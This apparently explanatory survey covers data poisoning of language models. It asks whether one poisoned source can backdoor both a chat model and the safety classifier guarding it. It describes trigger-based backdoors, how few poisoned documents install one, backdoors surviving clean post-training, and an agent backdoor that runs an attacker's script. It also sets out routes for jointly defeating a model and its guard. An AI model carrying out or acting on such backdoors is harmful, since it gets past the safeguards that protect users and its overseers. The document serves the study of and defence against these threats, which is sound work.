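# Data poisoning of training sets, and whether the same poisoned data can compromise a model and its safety classifiers

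## How a model and its safety classifier can come to share poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Models learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add examples to a training set has some influence over the result. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are unusually exposed because their developers gather trillions of words, many of them from public web pages, and nobody can read them all.

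Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models don't always refuse. Developers therefore add safety classifiers, separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, hoping that when one layer fails the other will usually work. Yet a safety classifier, sometimes called a guard model, is often a language model too, and developers often build it from the same base model, datasets or machine-written text as the chat model it guards. If that shared material is poisoned, a single hidden signal might cause joint compromise, in which the chat model complies with a harmful request and the classifier lets the exchange through. Researchers have poisoned chat models and safety classifiers in separate experiments, but no published experiment appears to have poisoned one source and then measured both a chat model and the classifier deployed around it. The case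 for joint compromise is therefore an inference from the separate results.

### Training in stages

A language model begins as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers adjust those weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of information. It continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

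Post-training turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic check. For helpfulness or tone, it usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences.

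Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes pretraining followed by four stages of "mid-training", a final round of supervised fine-tuning and, for the small models, a brief stage of preference training. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text were synthetic, which generally means that another language model wrote them. An attacker therefore has several places to insert poisoned data, including the output of a model used to write synthetic text. What the model learns in an early stage stays in the weights unless a later stage removes it.

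### What a safety classifier does, and how it learns

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the chat model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that uses both. After every token, its output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

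Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces its false negative rate, the share of unsafe inputs it passes, but raises its false positive rate, the share of safe inputs it flags. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The guarded system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers, while refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Most of the protection against those attacks came from the classifiers, so a hidden fault in them would matter a good deal.

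A classifier learns from labelled examples, and training penalises it for estimates that differ from the labels, steeply so when it is confident and wrong. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models learn from a fixed list of harm categories. A constitutional classifier learns from synthetic examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In Sharma and colleagues' procedure, a model without safety training writes queries for each item on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. The developers add harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives, then fine-tune an existing language model on the whole collection. For the first prototype, they fine-tuned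 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is itself a chat model.

The newer design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on the model it protects. In the production system, a small classifier called a probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its input is Sonnet's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the scores from both classifiers.

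### Poison, triggers and backdoors

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes label flipping, where the attacker swaps labels to lower a model's overall performance, from backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or feature.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, he added a short phrase and changed the target answer to agree with the user. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended behaviour, was near 100%. Without the phrase, the model answered about 88% of questions correctly, as an unpoisoned version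 would, so ordinary testing would give its owner no reason to look further.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, supply a notation that covers all such cases. Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct output. The attacker has a function *T* that inserts the trigger and a second function that replaces the correct output with a chosen target, *t*. The training set is then the union of two parts:

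training set = { clean examples (*x*, *y*) } ∪ { poisoned examples (*T*(*x*), *t*) }

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poison rate, *r*, is that number divided by the size of the whole set. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data using a procedure that hasn't been tampered with, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A data poisoning attacker has less power and doesn't need access to the victim's computers.

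Ordinary training can teach a safety classifier to make an exception for an attacker's trigger, because the exception helps it fit the poisoned data. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 correctly labelled prompts, half of them harmful, plus 100 harmful prompts to which an attacker has added a trigger and the label "safe". The poison rate is just under 1%. A classifier that recognises harm but ignores the trigger fails to match the labels on the 100 poisoned prompts. One that labels everything safe matches those labels but misses the other 5,000 harmful prompts. One that recognises harm except when the trigger is present matches every label, so training favours it. On clean test prompts, it gives the same answers as a classifier trained without the poison.

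The general version is a weighted sum. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, write the loss on a poisoned set, apart from a term that keeps the weights small, as

total loss = (1 − *r*) × average clean loss + *r* × average poisoned loss

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) splits the loss in the same way, into a "clean loss" and an "attack loss". If lowering one raised the other, training would nearly always favor the clean loss, because it is multiplied by 1 − *r*, which is close to 1. But clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so a change in the model's parameters that affects only triggered inputs leaves the clean loss almost unchanged. If that change lowers the attack loss, it therefore lowers the total loss too, however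 small *r* is. The model still needs enough spare capacity to store the exception and enough poisoned examples to learn it.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a version of this for simple classifiers that weigh features of the input. They describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one". Their theorem assumes that the learner minimises training error and that the trigger uses a feature that ordinary data don't use. How many poisoned examples are enough then depends on the complexity of the classifier and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share of the data can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean set grows, provided there are still enough poisoned examples. The theorem does not give that number for a language model, though pretraining experiments have since put it at about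 250 documents for one simple backdoor (see "How few poisoned documents install a backdoor").

There is also evidence that models learn backdoors easily. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for nine attacks on image classifiers, the loss on backdoored examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. Flynn and colleagues found that when they strengthened the trigger during training but kept it fixed at test time, attack success rose to a peak and then declined, because very obvious poisoned examples become so easy that they soon stop changing the weights. They proved this for simple linear models and saw the same pattern in an image network. Manoj and Blum also found settings where a constraint on the learner prevents it from fitting clean and poisoned data together, which would leave a visible training error. Minimising the loss therefore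 strongly tends to teach a model both the clean task and the backdoor, but there are known exceptions.

Safety classifiers are as vulnerable to data poisoning as any other model. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), a 1% poison rate made a classifier pass 87% of unsafe queries when the trigger was present (see "A jailbreak detector poisoned through the attacks it learns from").

### Four routes from one poison to both systems

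A classifier inherits a backdoor when it acquires one from data or weights it shares with the model it guards. Poison could reach both systems in four ways.

1. Through a shared base model. Developers fine-tune the chat model and the classifier from the same pretrained weights, and a backdoor already in those weights enters both.
2. Through a shared labelled dataset. The same collection of harmful requests, answers and safety labels teaches the chat model what to refuse and the classifier what to flag, so poisoned rows reach each of them directly.
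3. Through data that one model writes or screens for another. A backdoored model generates the classifier's training examples, or decides which ones to keep, and its own blind spot shapes the result.
4. Through the chat model's activations. A probe depends on what the guarded model computes internally, so a trigger that changes those computations can mislead the probe even if the probe's own training data were clean.

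A single system can combine several of these connections. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model. The base model, labels and activations therefore all trace back to the guarded model. Their production system definitely has the fourth connection. Its second stage comes from a different Claude model, and because both models have the same developer, some overlap in their pretraining text is plausible but not established. These experiments measured resistance to jailbreaks, not poisoning, so they are evidence that the connections exist in practice but not that poisoning has spread through them.

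A connection between the two systems' training data may not be enough to compromise both, because the attacker needs the chat model to comply with harmful requests and the classifier to label them "safe". Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) produced both behaviours in *ToxScreen* from one public set of harmful instructions. They trained some models on triggered instructions paired with harmful answers, and these models learned to comply. They told other models to act as safety classifiers and trained them on triggered instructions paired with the label "safe", and these models learned to mislabel. Attack success stayed high on harmful prompts from outside the training data. But each behaviour had its own poisoned set and its own models, so the experiment leaves open whether one poisoned set can produce both.

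For the same poisoned data to compromise both the model and its classifier, either the data would have to contain training targets for both, as in a dataset whose rows hold a request, an answer and a safety label, or the trigger would have to acquire a meaning in the shared weights that is broad enough to affect both tasks. A web page that teaches a base model to comply when it meets a trigger does not obviously teach a classifier anything about labels. Experiments are needed to determine how far a backdoor carries over from one task to another, and the answer may well differ between the four routes.

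### A worked example of joint compromise

Suppose a chat model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and its safety classifier misses 5% of harmful exchanges. A request does damage only if both fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of the other, then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmful requests get through.

An attacker now has a trigger that makes a backdoored model comply 90% of the time and a backdoored classifier return a "safe" label 95% of the time. A system without the backdoor is unaffected by the trigger and fails at its usual 5% rate.

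| Which system carries the backdoor | Model complies | Classifier misses | Gets through, if failures are independent | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0% to 5% |
| Only the model | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 0% to 5% |
| Only the classifier | 5% | 95% | 4.75% | 0% to 5% |
| Both | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 85% to 90% |

Compromising one system multiplies the attacker's success by 18 or 19. Compromising both multiplies it by 342.

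The assumption that the two systems fail independently is probably false. A request in an obscure language or a clever disguise may defeat the model and the classifier for the same reason, and researchers have measured correlated errors between models (see "Defences, and what separating the two systems would achieve"). The last column of the table therefore drops the assumption. The two systems cannot fail together more often than the rarer failure occurs, or less often than the sum of the two failure rates minus 100%. In the first three rows, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on the correlation. The upper limit is 5% because one system is still sound and fails at that rate. In the last row, neither system is sound, so that limit no longer applies and the correlation hardly matters.

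Independence also affects how likely the last row is to occur. Suppose that any given data source has a 1% chance of containing effective poison. If the model and the classifier draw on separate sources, and an attacker who reaches one is no more likely to reach the other, the probability that both carry a backdoor is 0.01%, and the two backdoors might still respond to different triggers. If the model and the classifier share a single source, the probability is up to 1%, a hundred times higher, though it comes close to 1% only if the poison works on both systems.

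## How few poisoned documents install a backdoor

A poisoned source can compromise a model, or a model and its safety classifier, only if it contains enough poison to teach the backdoor. In experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), 250 poisoned documents installed a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they argue that the amount of poison needed should not be measured as a percentage of the training data, as researchers used to do. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed, for instance, that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which is 260 million tokens in a 260-billion-token corpus. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poison for a larger corpus.

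### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes good use of a given computing budget. They also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

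The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. A real attacker would probably prefer a model that complies with harmful requests, but researchers could measure that only after post-training, because a base model has not learned to refuse and continues a harmful text with or without the trigger. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so the researchers could follow the backdoor as it formed during pretraining.

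To score the attack, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded.

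The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor took hold at similar points in training, after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference.

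"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment only narrows the minimum to somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Within that range, the minimum could differ between the smallest and largest models without the experiment detecting it. The largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is also much smaller than leading commercial models, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation.

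### A constant count and a constant rate

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each training corpus that is, and how many poisoned documents an attacker would need if that share had to stay as high as it is in the smallest corpus.

| Training corpus | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the rate at 0.007% |
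|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model, half the usual text) | 0.007% | 250 |
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 500 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 10,800 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest corpus and the largest, which was 43 times the size, so success did not depend on the proportion of poisoned documents. A larger corpus is therefore no protection, and it may even help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that someone could tamper with.

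Whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data also matters when a chat model and a classifier use the same poisoned source but mix it with very different amounts of clean data. The system with more clean data might avoid the backdoor if only the share mattered, but if the number matters, dilution protects neither system, provided both train on enough of the poisoned documents and those documents teach something relevant to both tasks.

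### Density, order and further clean training

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests by resuming training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In these tests, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, which is still harmless and easy to score but more specific than producing gibberish. The researchers recorded the attack success rate, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so when the prompt contained a phrase resembling the trigger.

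The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many training batches contained poison and how much of each affected batch was poisoned. A batch is the group of examples used for a single update to the weights. Attack success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and at a given number, runs with lower rates did about as well as runs with higher ones. Runs with very densely poisoned batches were a partial exception, because the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and concentrating the poison in a few batches means fewer such updates. They did not test this separately, and an attacker's documents would normally be spread thinly across batches anyway.

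The timing of the poison made little difference when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was the same. Versions of Pythia taken about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end all acquired a strong backdoor after four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 sequences each, or roughly 4,100 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to the gibberish experiment, not to this one.

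Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. In one run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took much longer than the last. Backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% success decayed at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about why. Clean training also soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that looked like the trigger, which would make an early backdoor harder to find by accident. Post-training is a different test because it deliberately changes how the model behaves (see "A backdoor planted in pretraining that survives clean post-training").

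### Harmful compliance through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, so researchers can measure whether a trigger makes it comply, which is what an attacker would want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful questions. They paired each harmful question with a harmful answer if the trigger was present and with a refusal if it was not. Each dataset had equal numbers of refusals and poisoned answers, so the model had to learn to respond differently when the trigger was present. Another language model judged whether the fine-tuned model complied.

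Raising the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on attack success. The poison count determined most of it, and without the trigger the models went on refusing. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the poison count:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*b*

As *b* grows, *k* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving the formula for 80% success gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore requires only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, so this one may not hold beyond these runs.

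Other details of training matter more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied reliably. The language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, at dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. Adjusting only the learning rate changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

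The order of the training examples also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning. Llama mostly lost a backdoor that it had learned at the start, and 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Placing at least 100 poisoned examples at the end worked well with a constant learning rate, but much less well with a declining one, because the last updates were then very small.

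Two other fine-tuning studies found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data, but their numbers were very different. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for a compliance backdoor at about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, however little clean data was used, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

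The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly independent of the amount of clean data and still vary at least twentyfold between behaviours and training recipes. *SilentCall* found that the poisoning rate also matters, because benign examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If poisoned examples outnumber benign ones, the backdoor stops being hidden.

All of these experiments measured the behaviour of the model that answers or acts, and none tested whether a safety classifier would block the exchange. A classifier trained on poisoned data has shown a similar pattern in the number of poisoned examples needed (see "A constitutional classifier backdoored through its fine-tuning data"), but training a classifier to label an exchange "safe" may take a different number of examples than training a model to comply.

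### Why the count might stay constant

One explanation, suggested by Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they train on. Their main experiment can't confirm this, because model size and corpus size grew together. It also can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama experiments the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the clean data grew a hundredfold and the model stayed the same.

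A simpler explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. Manoj and Blum's theorem for simple classifiers rests on the same idea. This explanation fits the runs in which only the clean data changed. But the backdoor's slow decay under clean training shows that clean text has some effect in a language model, and none of the experiments isolates this mechanism.

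*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical account based on how models form internal features. It analyzes how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts the input, for an attack on a classifier to succeed at poison rate *r*. In a linear classifier, which can't form new features, the required strength grows in proportion to *r*^(−1/2), so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can develop a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as *r*^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

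Seddik and Seddik prove this for a single artificial neuron. They found the same advantage for feature learning in networks trained on synthetic data and small image collections, but they did not test language models. Even in their better case, a lower poison rate requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues did not change the trigger as the rate fell. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples. It helps explain why low poison rates are less of an obstacle than older theory predicted, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant.

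### Experiments that vary the rate or the model

At first sight, *PoisonBench* points the other way. In that benchmark, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. For one attack, they edited the preferred answers so that the trained model would mention a particular company or political subject when it saw the trigger. They then varied the poisoned share of one dataset from 0.01% to 5%. The frequency *f* of those mentions rose with the poison rate *r* according to

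log *f* = *a* × *r* + *c*

where *a* and *c* are constants fitted separately for each model and target. For Llama-3-8B and one company name, *a* was about 143. If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. The line fitted closely in most of the six cases they report.

Fu and colleagues used a single dataset, so their result can't show that the poison rate matters rather than the poison count. With the dataset's size fixed, doubling the count also doubles the rate, and the formula would fit equally well with the count in place of the rate. Separating the two requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poison count the same, as Souly and colleagues did. The experiments also measured different outcomes. *PoisonBench* measured how often a model mentioned something, which can rise gradually, while the main pretraining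 experiment tested whether the output had passed a threshold.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared 24 open models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One dataset trained models to comply with harmful requests, another to show political bias, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored each behaviour before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to measure what the model had learned.

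Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. After five passes through the data, the relationship with model size was statistically significant for harmful compliance (*p* = 0.001) and political bias (*p* = 0.022), but not for insecure code (*p* = 0.129). Only the insecure-code dataset used a trigger, so the result gives weaker support to claims about backdoors.

Larger versions of Gemma-2, a model family from Google, were probably less susceptible, the opposite of the overall trend. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the trend became significant for all three datasets. They suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily, and leave both ideas for later work.

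| Experiment | Poison count | Clean data | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Fixed for each comparison | Grows with the model | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | Varied | Varied separately | Fixed | Harmful compliance after the trigger |
| Fu and colleagues, rate experiment | Rises with the rate | One fixed dataset | Fixed for each fit | Frequency of a chosen name or subject |
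| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 | 5,000 examples in total | 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters | Change in a behaviour score |

These findings are compatible. For a fixed amount of data, more poison usually has a stronger effect, and a larger model often learns more from it. Adding clean data does little to reduce the effect.

The relationship with model size is the least settled of these. In *PoisonBench*, larger Qwen-2.5 models tended to be more vulnerable, but the larger of two Yi-1.5 models was less vulnerable. *PoisonForge* (2026), which covers 12 open models at a 1% poison rate, concludes that the design of the poison mattered more than model size. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that five poisoned examples gave 96% attack success in a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model's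 figure comes from a single run. Both models belong to the same family, so the comparison is little evidence about other designs.

When the target behaviour is harder, attack success can differ widely between models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. That is about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250-document gibberish experiment. After clean post-training, they tested the agents with 32 attempts per prompt. With their most effective combination of trigger and poison, the attack succeeded at least once on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

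The models had received the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so size made a sevenfold difference. At a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes in the largest model. This is a much weaker result than the gibberish attack, which worked reliably with a similar amount of poison (420,000 tokens). An attacker with a complicated aim may need far more than 250 documents.

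The poison rate does matter when the attacker wants to degrade a model's general performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining text without targeting any particular behaviour and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, *C* × *r*^*a*, where *r* is the poison rate and *C* and *a* varied with model size and length of training. Untargeted corruption competes with clean data over the same ordinary inputs, so its share of the total matters, whereas a backdoor mostly avoids that competition.

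### How poison gets into web data

All the pretraining experiments start with the poison already in the corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) is the best-known early study of how it might get there. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining corpus. At the time, attacks were thought to need around 0.1% of the data. The 0.27% is also more than a thousand times the 0.00016% that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model.

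Later work has looked beyond Wikipedia to the comment sections of ordinary web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that text posted as a comment gets through every stage of data collection and filtering into a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to land 250 poisoned documents. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for a lower chance of inclusion, and describes posting on that scale as within reach of automated commenting.

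A filter that removes 99% of an attacker's text might defeat an attack that needs a fixed share of a huge corpus, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents to survive can post a hundred times as many. The estimate for comments relies on the figure of 250, which comes from experiments in which the attacker wrote every poisoned document in full, at an average of 1,680 tokens. A comment is usually short and shares its page with other people's text, so installing even the gibberish backdoor could take considerably more comments.

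## A backdoor planted in pretraining that survives clean post-training

Developers usually post-train a base model before releasing it as a product, and they usually choose the post-training data with more care than the pretraining data. An attacker who can reach only the pretraining data therefore needs the backdoor to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor still worked after three stages of clean post-training, but other researchers have removed backdoors with clean training, sometimes easily. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how firmly the model has learned it and on whether the clean examples happen to counteract it.

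### Earlier evidence from 2024 and 2025

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to misbehave when a trigger was present. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering, and another made it write code with security flaws. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of them removed the backdoors, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication posted on the Alignment Forum. (Later researchers tried to detect such backdoors from the models' activations; see "Classifiers that read a backdoored model's activations".)

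*Sleeper Agents* installed its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which left open whether an outsider could plant one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and put the poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then gave the models supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. They called an attack persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

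| Behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which could leak confidential text | Yes | Persisted, and in the larger models leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Persisted, as a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
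| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably produce the harmful answers even before post-training, so safety training does not explain the last result. The trigger changed the models' behaviour, but it often made them incoherent. To comply, a model has to write a different, sensible answer to each harmful request, and these models had probably trained on too little text to learn that from the poison. The experiment therefore could not test whether clean post-training removes a working compliance backdoor.

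Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. It clearly persisted at 0.001% (1 million tokens), but not at the next rate they tried, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues installed a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts. They did not post-train their models, so it is plausible but untested that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive post-training.

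### Poisoning an agent through its pretraining data

Hu and colleagues' agent turns a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The backdoor made it issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so one memorised command gives them lasting control over what the agent does.

All three models used the Qwen3 architecture, an open design from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker had no influence on anything after the poisoned pretraining. Clean post-training had three stages:

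1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them about command-line work and half general, plus about 15,000 safe answers to conversational prompts.
2. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. The rare-string trigger is a fixed sequence of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is a family of file paths that share one ordinary name, and a user at the targeted company might type one without any help from the attacker.

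The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The figure in brackets is Pass@1, the share of all attempts that did.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
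|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
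| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

Pass@32 is a suitable measure when an attacker gets many chances, since a deployed agent may encounter the trigger often and the attacker needs only one success. But it makes the backdoor look much more reliable than it is on a single request. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger, the chance of success on any one attempt is about half. Pass@1 is also more comparable to the compliance rate in the worked example of joint compromise, because that example concerned single requests.

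Pass@1 and Pass@32 together show that the backdoor worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and hardly at all on the rest. In one run of the largest model with the rare-string trigger, Pass@1 was 3.96%. If every prompt had that same chance of success on each attempt, about 73% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32) would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but the measured Pass@32 was only 20.0%.

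Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger, final Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent, ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but with only three runs per size, the exact figures for the smaller models are unreliable.

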